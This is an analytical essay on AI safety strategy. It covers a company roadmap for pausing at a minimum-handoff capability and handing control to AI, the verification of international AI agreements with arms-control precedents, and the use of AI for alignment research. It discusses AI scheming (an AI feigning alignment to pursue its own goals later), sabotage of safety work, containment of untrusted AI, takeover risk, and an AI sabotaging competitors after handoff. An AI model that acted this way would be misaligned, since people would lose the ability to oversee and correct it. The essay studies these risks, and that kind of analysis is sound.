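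The roadmap is for a situation called Plan C, in which a company has a short lead. The name comes from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which orders five plans by how much political will they need. His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody works on the problem.

In Plan C, the leading company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor. Its leaders are worried enough about AI takeover to slow down for several months, but would still accept a large chance of takeover to improve their odds of winning. The roadmap also suits a world where the US government regulates AI companies as strictly as it can without losing to China.

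Greenblatt and Larsen describe the draft as very rough and ask people to read it as internal research notes. Another writer reorganised it into a published distillation. Larsen agreed with the start of its strategy section but had no time to review the rest properly, and Greenblatt did not reply.

### What starts each phase

| Phase | Starts when | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | It has already begun | Get ready for riskier and more useful AI |
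| 2. Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes research labour at the company three times as productive | Limit the danger from AI while getting safety work out of it |
| 3. Pause | AI is just capable enough to manage AI development | Spend most of the lead on making that AI trustworthy |
| 4. Post-handoff | People let the AI take over that management | The AI aligns its successors and deals with competitors |

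During the preparation phase, AI is too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research. The phase ends when AI more than triples the productivity of AI research labour, or when it can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. The phase can therefore end before the company is ready, as can the chapters of Bowman's checklist.

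Tripling labour doesn't triple the rate of progress, because experiments also need compute. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the overall rate of progress, may therefore be harder to reach than a tripling of labour. Outsiders can't easily tell how close either threshold is, because most of the relevant data is available only to the companies. *Lines of Defense for Transformative AI* (Fae Initiative, 2026) reports that METR warned in November that self-improving AI may be imminent, but also cites sceptics and tests in which AI agents struggled with open-ended research.

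In Phase 2, unlike in Phase 1, AI is very useful for safety work and capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern. A scheming AI pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue its own goals later. The company therefore has to use AI that it can't fully trust, as in the middle chapter of the checklist.

Much of this AI labour would go into safety research and preparations for handoff. Some would go into buying time, for example by improving the technology for verifying an international agreement or by producing demonstrations that convince governments of the danger. Greenblatt and Larsen hope that clear evidence of scheming would help bring about Plan A, but they warn that the government might not act on it, and that the company might have to keep using AI it has repeatedly caught misbehaving.

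In the alignment work, researchers first rule out anything that would make their tests misleading, above all scheming, then build good tests of behaviour, and finally improve the AI until it does well on them. This order makes sense because a scheming AI could behave perfectly during a test. But as Greenblatt and Julian Stastny recommend in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the last step can start before anyone has ruled out scheming. The AI may turn out not to be scheming, and some of the improvements may carry over even if it is. The company can't rely on good test results, though, until it has dealt with scheming.

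### The capability at which a handoff becomes possible

By default, the pause starts at a level that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, for "minimum handoff". At handoff, people let AI do virtually all the work of developing its successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. An AI reaches Min-H when its general abilities, perhaps with some narrow improvements, would be enough for this work if it were also sufficiently aligned. At the least, it must be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work. Because a badly misaligned AI can also reach Min-H, the company has to stop there before handing anything over.

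Nobody knows where this threshold lies. Larsen is 80% confident that AI research would be going between 5 and 100 times as fast by then. The range is wide partly because a handoff requires good judgement on conceptual questions, where mistakes are hard to detect. AI is currently better at writing code than at answering such questions. If that gap persists, AI may be extraordinarily good at everything else by the time its judgement is good enough for a handoff.

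Redwood Research raises the related concern that a handoff might require an AI to learn from limited experience as efficiently as top human experts do. With that ability and far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, the AI could quickly become very superhuman. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively think a handoff doesn't require this ability, but they are unsure. If it does, pausing at Min-H may be much more dangerous than the name suggests.

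The company can bring Min-H closer by training AI specifically in conceptual research, for instance by asking it to rediscover results in physics or economics. The handoff would then require less general capability. But this training is also capabilities research and could speed up AI development, so Greenblatt and Larsen advise care.

### Why the company should wait until then

The distiller found the draft's explanation for stopping at Min-H "pretty fuzzy" and reconstructed the argument. The company should eventually hand off to AI that is just capable enough for the job, provided it has made the AI aligned and competent at safety work. Until then, the more capable the AI is when the company pauses, the more safety research it can help complete in each month of the lead. Researchers may also learn more from studying stronger systems. The company should therefore keep increasing the AI's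 capability until it reaches Min-H, then pause.

Waiting doesn't by itself shorten the pause, because a company that advances as fast as its competitors keeps the same lead in months until it slows down. Alexander (2026) defends the same approach in *Against SURA*. He wants careful companies to "burn the lead" at the last moment, so that they can do alignment research with AI that is almost superintelligent. He calls this dangerous but struggles to think of anything better if a global pause is impossible. If two careful companies are ahead, they could pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts.

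Greenblatt and Stastny give reasons for handing off to AI that is close to the minimum capability needed. Weaker AI is less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less harmful if someone steals it. It would also be fast enough, since AI at the level of top experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. More capable AI might do the later work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but people would still need months to prepare a safe handoff, so the extra speed would save little time overall.

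These are good reasons for handing off to a fairly weak system, but they don't settle when to pause. Greenblatt and Stastny concede that the best level of AI for safety research before the handoff could be well above the minimum. In that case, the company would use the stronger systems for research but still hand off to AI near the minimum.

The distiller also noticed that the argument for waiting needs a premise that the draft doesn't state. Given the safeguards the company expects to have, existential risk before Min-H has to be fairly low compared with the risk afterwards. Otherwise the company might lose control of its AI before the months of productive research it was waiting for.

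Greenblatt and Larsen come close to the premise when they consider what to do if safeguards stop working before Min-H. They think overall risk under Plan C is probably lowest if the company accepts some risk of losing control early in exchange for more time to make the handoff safe. But they don't estimate either risk, so readers can't check the comparison.

### When to pause earlier or later

Safeguards failing is still the most natural reason to pause early, since the company would stop just before building AI that it might not be able to control. An early pause is easier to accept if the company has a large lead, because it could pause before Min-H and still have enough time to pause again once it got there, though Greenblatt and Larsen think such a lead is unlikely under Plan C.

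In the other case, Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and algorithms. If the American company slows down, there is less to steal, so the Chinese developers slow down too and the lead barely shrinks. The company could then slow to the pace Chinese developers could manage without stealing its work. It might pause at Min-H later, or never stop completely.

Going beyond Min-H makes sense if a lack of more capable AI is holding back safety research and the company can still control such AI. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that this will happen, because they expect research to be limited by how quickly people can understand and check the results. This raises a difficulty for their default too. If people can't keep up with AI somewhat weaker than Min-H, more capable AI stops helping safety research earlier, and the company should stop increasing capabilities earlier as well.

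A company could also continue to stronger AI before it had finished preparing the handoff, if it had a method it was confident would prevent scheming in that AI. It might need stronger AI for a strategy other than a handoff. If the leadership refuses to slow down at all, the safety team may have to do its most important work with whatever AI exists by then.

### An example with a six-month lead

An example with invented figures shows how much risk the company could accept in return for a later pause. Suppose two companies each have a six-month lead. Each keeps one month for the AI to use after the handoff, which leaves five months for the pause.

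The early company pauses when AI multiplies the speed of safety research by 3. It gets 5 × 3 = 15 months' worth of ordinary safety work. The late company waits until the multiplier is 10 and gets 5 × 10 = 50 months' worth.

The early company can't hand off yet, because its AI isn't capable enough. It still has to climb to Min-H after its pause, but it does so with 15 months of extra safety work behind it. To give the early company every advantage, assume that this work makes its climb completely safe. Let d be the chance that the late company suffers a disaster on its own climb. The gain from waiting disappears when

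(1 − d) × chance of a good handoff after 50 months' work = chance of a good handoff after 15 months' work

or, rearranged,

d = 1 − (chance after 15 months' work ÷ chance after 50 months' work)

| How much the additional work helps | Chance of a good handoff after 15 months' work | Chance after 50 months' work | Chance of disaster that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 30% | 60% | 50% |
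| Moderately | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| Slightly | 54% | 60% | 10% |

If the climb carries a 5% risk of disaster, waiting is better in every row. At 20%, waiting is better in the first two rows but worse in the last. So the unstated premise is enough to justify waiting if the risk is very low, but otherwise we also need to know how much the handoff would improve with more safety work. The roadmap doesn't estimate this.

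Even if its lead shrank to 2.5 months during the climb, the late company would get as much work done as the early one, since (2.5 − 1) × 10 = 15. A company can also split its pause. For example, two months at the lower level and three at the higher would yield (2 × 3) + (3 × 10) = 36 months' worth of work. Each month moved to the earlier pause reduces the total by seven months' worth of work, which may be worthwhile if it makes the climb much safer.

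However, the multipliers may be too high. One estimate in the roadmap, which the distiller attributes to Greenblatt, puts the speed-up in safety research at the speed-up in AI research raised to the power of 0.6. Safety research gains less because its concepts are less clear and its results are harder to verify.

| Speed-up in AI research | Speed-up in safety research |
|---|---|
| 3 (start of Phase 2) | 1.9 |
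| 5 (low end of Larsen's interval for Min-H) | 2.6 |
| 15 (AI that outperforms the best human coders) | 5.1 |
| 46 | 10 |
| 100 (high end of Larsen's interval) | 16 |

Under this rule, the late company has to wait until AI research is 46 times as fast. Greenblatt expects safety research to fall slightly further behind at such speeds, so the company might have to wait longer. If Min-H is at the low end of Larsen's interval, AI will qualify for a handoff before it triples the speed of safety research, and the company will gain little by delaying its pause.

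The example also treats all safety work as interchangeable, but fifty months of AI output is much less useful if people have time to check only ten months' worth. If the AI is scheming, some of the output may be sabotage. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the late company takes by spending its five-month pause with more dangerous systems. On the other hand, the early company's results may not carry over to stronger AI, in which case it will have spent its lead on the wrong systems.

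### Ending the pause

The pause ends when the company hands over to its AI, but Greenblatt and Larsen give no fixed standard for when the AI is ready. More evidence of scheming favors a longer pause, and a fast competitor favors a shorter one. Redwood Research would have the company hand off once the company's best guess is that this is better than the alternatives. The alternatives get worse as time runs out, so this point may come while a handoff is still extremely risky. Two companies with equally trustworthy AI could reach opposite decisions because one is a month ahead of its competitor and the other is half a year ahead.

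Greenblatt and Stastny would prefer to take enough time at each stage and require something like a safety case before any further increase in capability, but they don't expect this to happen. A company with a short lead can't strictly require that alignment be solved before the handoff, because its competitors won't wait.

Instead, they hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AI that takes over only has to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all three respects. This partly avoids the circular dependency that Bowman also faced. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they don't know how it works or how hard it is to reach.

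The company also has to end its pause before the lead is gone, because the AI will need some of that time. Greenblatt thinks well-prepared AI would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He admits that the company probably won't know how much time to leave.

### After the handoff

In Phase 4, the people at the company no longer need an overall strategy. The AI does, because it has to keep its successors aligned while staying ahead of competitors, or else find a way to slow them down. Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways in which this could end without anyone building a misaligned superintelligence:

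- The AI finds a method of alignment cheap enough that competitors adopt it too.
- Alignment stays expensive, but the AI outruns its competitors anyway.
- Governments stop the competitors or make everyone use the expensive method.
- The AI sabotages competitors, or the company takes over the world.

The last of these would be a different kind of catastrophe for most people. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to remain correctable by some group of people, for example part of the US government, and they want humans to decide long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth. These are goals for the handoff, but the four-phase order does nothing to ensure them.

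Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know that handing control to AI is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. This is a strong reason to prefer a halt or Plan A, but it doesn't help a company that has failed to get either.

The roadmap includes other exits. The company could use AI to develop whole brain emulation, which would let human minds run on computers at AI speeds. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that even a huge effort would take three to five years once fairly powerful AI exists. A lead of at most 12 months is far too short. The company could also seek a military advantage and use it to gain time, but this would work much better with a government's support.

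The company could instead stop for good and let competitors overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever was ahead, and its sacrifice would show governments that it was serious. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly refuse, though they find it quite plausible that stopping will look obviously right in hindsight. Alexander rejects the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what their competitors do. The case for stopping depends largely on whether the new leader would use the safety methods it was given. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that it would use them successfully, but they point out that this belief is convenient for a leading company.

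### What companies will probably do instead

Greenblatt and Larsen recommend the roadmap for a company with limited resources, but they expect what actually happens to be much less reasonable. Even if a company follows the roadmap, they think "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover".

They predict that companies will go past Min-H too quickly and hand off too late, because people will want to stay involved. There may never be a decision to hand off. AI will become too fast to follow, and people will approve what it does without understanding it. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) gives an example from an earlier scenario in which superintelligent systems obey a human committee. The committee is formally in charge, but the systems make nearly all the most important decisions.

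In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Under Plan C, those tools don't arrive in time, and the pause depends on one company's leaders resisting the pressure just as their AI is becoming most valuable.

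The argument for a later pause could make it easier for them to give in. At any level of capability, they could say that the next model would do safety research faster and that the company should wait for it. Greenblatt and Stastny worry about this use of safety as an excuse, which is one reason they favour handing off near the minimum. Greenblatt and Larsen want companies to measure the thresholds and watch closely for when they cross them. To measure Min-H, the company would need, before Phase 2 ends, a test of whether AI can do conceptual work that people find hard to check.

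## Must verification come before agreement?

Four of the plans depend on an international agreement, and they differ on whether reliable verification must exist before states commit. Miotti thinks governments should decide first and will then find a way to verify compliance. MIRI's plan begins with a declaration but tests inspection methods before the halt. Belfield's plan leaves inspections of data centres until last. Under Plan A, neither government slows down until it can tell whether the other is slowing down too.

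*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why a government might insist on verification before it signs an agreement. If it makes its own developers take precautions while a rival cheats, it weakens its own industry and still faces the dangers from the rival's systems. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), better ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. But states reached other arms-control agreements in a different order.

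### Treaties limited to what each side could see

Talks on banning all nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspections. On a seismograph, a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer the two countries and Britain took less than two weeks to agree on the text of a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests.

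The 1963 treaty has no inspectors because its parties could already detect violations from outside. An American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and the United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions within days of the treaty taking effect. The three governments stopped testing above ground but carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

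In this case the means of detection came first, and the negotiators limited the ban to what those means could detect. SALT I, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, followed the same pattern. It froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. Scher and colleagues note that each side also promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation.

Scher and colleagues also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI training. Neither side could measure the other's explosions precisely from abroad, because the strength of a seismic signal depends partly on the local rock. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, though many American seismologists thought the accusation came from misjudging the rock. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after each country had measured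 an explosion at the other's test site and the two had agreed on new inspection rules. Until then, both had said they would respect the cap. A cap that neither country could check well therefore restrained both for 16 years, but it also caused a dispute over compliance.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not set up a body to inspect for violations. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. It therefore expected to lose little if another country cheated. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

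The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

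Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add the inspections it lacked. They negotiated for six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Signing first and settling verification later can be risky, because members may feel less pressure to accept inspectors once a treaty is in force.

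### Inspectors before, during and after the treaty

States had a modest nuclear inspectorate before they agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the more demanding inspection rules came afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and the NPT opened for signature in 1968. The agency's early task was largely to spread civilian nuclear technology, and its inspectors checked only the reactors and materials that states had placed under its safeguards. The NPT required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and gave them a deadline for negotiating the terms. The agency then worked out a standard agreement, which it published in 1972.

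Those rules focused on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency responded with a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. Each state decides whether to accept it. The agency had time to correct its mistake because making material for a bomb is slow and needs large plants, and Iraq still had no bomb after years of work.

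The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, included inspections from the start. Its negotiators knew how badly the biological weapons ban had gone. Because industry uses many of the same chemicals in ordinary products, they also needed routine checks in commercial factories that would not reveal trade secrets. The negotiations took more than a decade, and several governments held trial inspections at chemical plants during the talks.

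By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, and Scher and colleagues copy this rule in their draft. But no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, and inspectors can't help much if governments are reluctant to send them.

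The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 had the most preparation. An international group of seismologists started planning a monitoring system in 1976, almost two decades before formal negotiations began, and organised worldwide trials of it. The treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, most of which are now running. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including one of less than a kiloton.

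Yet the treaty is still not in force, because several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Until they do, nobody can use its on-site inspection provisions. So verification can be ready for decades without producing a binding agreement. Verification also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

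### When agreement can come first

These cases suggest a simple test. States can commit themselves before they have inspectors if

time to detect cheating + time to respond < time until cheating pays off

The 1963 ban met this condition because each side could detect an explosion quickly and no single test would decide the arms race. Detection was much slower under the NPT, but building a bomb was also slow. Detecting biological weapons violations took many years, and the world escaped the worst consequences mainly because the Soviet Union never used the weapons it had built.

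Agreement can also come before verification if a state would gain little by cheating. This is a weaker basis, since each side has to judge how much the other thinks it would gain. American officials thought germ weapons had little military value, but the Soviet leadership evidently disagreed.

States may also sign early when they give up very little, as Trump and Xi did with their pledge on military AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how the pledge would work, and Harack and colleagues expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to check even after five years of serious effort. Neither side can learn from such an undemanding pledge whether the other would keep a more demanding one.

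### Training, research and the running of models

A limit on very large training runs comes closest to meeting the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous system needs 10^27 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at about 10^20 FLOP per second, would take 116 days to train it. If other governments need 30 days to notice and 60 to respond, they can stop the run 26 days before it finishes. But with a million chips the run would take only 12 days, so inspectors would have to be on site before anybody broke the rule.

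The 1963 treaty is also an imperfect comparison because a nuclear explosion is itself the violation, whereas satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are doing.

Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing to switch chips off, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a complete shutdown reliable even where subtler methods fail, provided that the chips are in monitored buildings. But a shutdown would also stop all the permitted uses of those chips. Better verification would let harmless work continue, so governments would give up less and could accept an agreement more easily. On this view, governments need new technology mainly to make an agreement acceptable, rather than to make one possible at all.

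Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites may miss sites that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They cite a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities, though it was looking only for large sites. As algorithms improve and a dangerous system needs fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other controls do. If governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of the agreement, which is another reason to begin tracking before anyone signs.

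A ban on AI research is more like the biological weapons ban than the nuclear test ban, because researchers don't need distinctive buildings and much of their work has harmless uses. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* called verifying such a ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. Baker and colleagues hope that secrets will be hard to keep because so many people take part in frontier development. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But Biopreparat and its military counterparts employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. A closed state that watches its scientists can keep a large program secret, and it will need fewer scientists as AI takes over more of the research.

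The same talk suggests why governments might gain little by cheating. A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that understood this would have no reason to build one in secret. That would be a good basis for an early agreement if every major government believed it, but a government that expected to keep control would have a strong incentive to build one. The speaker also compared the market for ozone-destroying CFCs when governments restricted them, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's value in 2025, $4 trillion.

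Rules on running existing models fit the test worst. A copied model can be useful within hours, and a small group may need only a few chips to run it. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even at a smaller scale. Inspectors could examine companies' public products, but this would not reveal a model that a government uses for cyberattacks or a company uses for its own research. Verification does have to come first for such rules, and it may never be good enough for small-scale use. This strengthens MIRI's case for stopping training before dangerous models exist.

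### What inspectors could use today

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions:

- Did a declared training run, or a declared use of a model, happen as described?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Are known data centres doing anything they have not declared?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

Inspectors need good answers to all four questions, because a cheat will exploit whichever one they answer worst. The team describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually answer all four. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to record the data passing between them and the other to measure things like power use. The sixth uses security features built into the chips.

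*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. The table combines the three assessments.

| Method | Readiness | Main gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable at short notice | Depends on whether people talk | Baker and colleagues |
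| Satellite images | Usable for large sites | May miss sites below about 10 megawatts | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Usable now | Leave out data centres that companies run for themselves | Ansari |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Usable if the operator cooperates | Researchers have not systematically tested it against evasion | Ansari |
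| Sensors and recorders attached to chips | Need development | Unsolved problems of analysis; may need millions of devices | Baker and colleagues |
| Meters inside chips that count operations | Need research and new chips | No working prototype | Ansari |

The software for recognising training reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody was trying to fool it. A government breaking a treaty would disguise training as something else, so this promising result is still far from a usable inspection method.

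Physical inspection is available now too, and MIRI relies on it for the start of its proposed halt. But Harack and colleagues say that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they introduced them today. The positions differ mainly because Harack and colleagues assume that the data centres do secret work for armies and intelligence agencies, and want checks that would not expose it. They also assume that developers can spread training across many sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Governments could start much sooner if they were frightened enough to let a rival's inspectors stand beside their chips.

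### How long the rest would take

Estimates of how long it will take to get verification ready vary because they describe different equipment. Plan A allows one to two years to finish the devices it would install at licensed sites. Harack and colleagues expect rules on data-centre computing to be verifiable after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. Their scheme needs special hardware in the data centres and another data centre that both sides have checked, where computers can test a country's records without revealing them.

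Meters inside chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the work began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread five and a half to eight years later, between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that today's concentrated chip industry, which makes such controls practical, may not last much longer than that.

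Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they say rivals will probably be able to get around the devices and the chip features until researchers have made substantial progress. Security inside chips has a mixed record, and the team cites 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But their readings are less precise, so they suit the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

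The estimates all assume serious effort, but most of the specific problems Baker and colleagues list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one type of secure device, and an expected $2–10 million more for hardware mechanisms in 2025. By comparison, Plan A puts the cost of its first devices at several billion dollars.

Researchers have since taken up some of these problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on the network recorders that Baker and colleagues proposed and aims to capture everything that enters or leaves a cluster. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including in cases where the operator hid training inside a declared job of answering users. Earlier tests left out this kind of deception, but a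 single chip in a laboratory is very different from a data centre run by a hostile government. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly wrote that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing (Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

Governments could test some simpler verification tools without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking an exported chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers, and asking buyers at random to return chips at short notice. These checks would help the United States enforce its export rules now, and would show whether the methods work before an AI agreement depends on them. The think tank IFP recommends using the new US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. Experts can do this work long before their governments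 agree on a ban, as the seismologists who started in 1976 showed.

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a post on nacicankaya's blog, reports no clear consensus on how much tested, ready-to-use verification equipment would change governments' decisions. It does argue that the lack of robust verification is a significant reason why people see an AI arms race as inevitable. If leaders act before the equipment is ready, they could follow the NPT and write a deadline for stronger inspections into the agreement. Until the new devices worked, inspectors would have to watch the chips in person or keep them switched off. That would give each government a strong reason to finish the devices quickly, an incentive that members of the Biological Weapons Convention never had.

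## Must safety research wait for more capable AI?

An agreement between governments can gain time, but someone must then use it to make AI safe, and the plans disagree about who that should be. *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's agreement put a science of safe AI before more capable systems. Bowman's checklist, Plan A and the roadmap for a company with a short lead put more capable systems first, because they rely on those systems to produce much of the science.

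### The two arguments

The case for doing the science first goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how to align an AI much more capable than people, and building one without that knowledge could kill everyone.
2. An AI capable enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to use until somebody had solved it. (Disputed)
3. People therefore have to do most of the research themselves.
4. They can finish it in the time available, which governments can extend by halting AI development. (Disputed)
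5. So the science should come before more capable systems.

The case for building more capable AI first starts from the same danger:

1. AI will greatly speed up the research that makes AI more capable.
2. People working alone on safety will then fall too far behind, because governments are unlikely to hold AI back for long enough. (Disputed)
3. AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. (Disputed)
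4. People can check its results well enough to rely on them. (Disputed)
5. So developers should build AI of that kind, stay at that level for as long as they can, and have it do the research.

The disagreement about time is partly about how long a political agreement to halt AI development would last. If agreements broke down at the rate Plan A predicts for its own deal, one would have about a 25% chance of lasting 20 years, the length of the ban in *A Narrow Path*. Someone who expects a halt to be more durable can allow human researchers more time.

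The disagreement is also about how hard alignment is, and some supporters of a halt are very pessimistic. In early 2024, MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought people shouldn't attempt to solve alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human minds first, for example by running them on computers, and have the smarter people who resulted work on alignment. This adds a step that could take a long time, and the halt would have to last even longer.

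### Carlsmith's case for using AI

Joe Carlsmith made the fullest case for relying on AI in a series of essays he wrote in 2025 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. That November he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

Carlsmith describes each developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The frontier has to stay inside the range. Safety researchers can extend the range, better tests and forecasts can show where both limits are, and companies or governments can hold the frontier back.

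Carlsmith calls intermediate goals "waystations". They include a global pause, AI that can do alignment research, running human minds on computers, proving mathematically that a system is safe, and building AI that helps governments to arrange a pause. Reaching a good waystation makes the remaining steps easier, for clear reasons. Carlsmith doesn't put the waystations in a fixed order and thinks people can work towards many at once, so his scheme contains fewer claims that one step depends on another than most of the plans do.

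*AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, AI does research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can use safely does research that lets them safely use more capable AI. According to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the second loop has to outpace or restrain the first at every stage. If only capabilities research gets help from AI, people will soon have systems they can't control, unless they can hold development back for a long time.

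Carlsmith would like developers to stop in a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to radically improve safety research but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. They would stay there as long as possible, learn to get useful work out of the AI and devote much of that work to safety. His final step is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

He admits that the sweet spot may not exist. AI might already be able to overpower people by the time it can help them, or it might improve too fast for anyone to use the sweet spot. In the comments, John Wentworth added that the safety range is ambiguous, because the most capable AI a company could handle if its staff did everything right may be far more capable than what they would handle safely in practice. Wentworth also pointed out that survival depends on every developer's limits, not just one company's. Both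 points suggest that the sweet spot is narrower in practice than in theory.

Even so, Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help before trying very seriously to use it. He considers alignment research the most important use, and examines it separately in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Some of the effort to use AI can begin now. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. But Carlsmith sees a risk that people who start too early could waste time on work that a slightly better model would do far more efficiently.

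### Is the plan circular?

The best-known objection to using AI for alignment work is that the AI would already have to be trustworthy. Carlsmith quotes a blunt version by Leahy and colleagues (2024), who call this an "ordering error". They argue that people have to achieve alignment before they can safely use AI to help with it, and that a plan that relies on unaligned AI "never pays the cost of alignment".

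In a stronger version of the objection, people must either trust an AI or check its work before they rely on its alignment research. They can't trust it until they know how to align it. To check its work, they need to understand alignment well enough to spot a subtle mistake, and that understanding may be most of what they were missing.

Part of the answer is that checking a result is often much easier than discovering it. A mathematician can follow a proof she could never have found. The AI in the sweet spot also doesn't have to be trustworthy. If it can't escape or seize power, researchers can use it even if its motives are bad, as long as they can tell good work from bad. Bowman similarly relies on monitored systems, and Plan A relies on contained ones.

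Containment avoids the circularity only for a while. Carlsmith expects it won't be enough on its own for a superintelligence, so at some point people will have to depend on an AI choosing not to disempower them. By then, the contained systems must have helped produce a working alignment method. The plan isn't circular in principle, but it depends on AI being useful before it is dangerous and on people being able to check what it does, which are the two premises the objection challenges.

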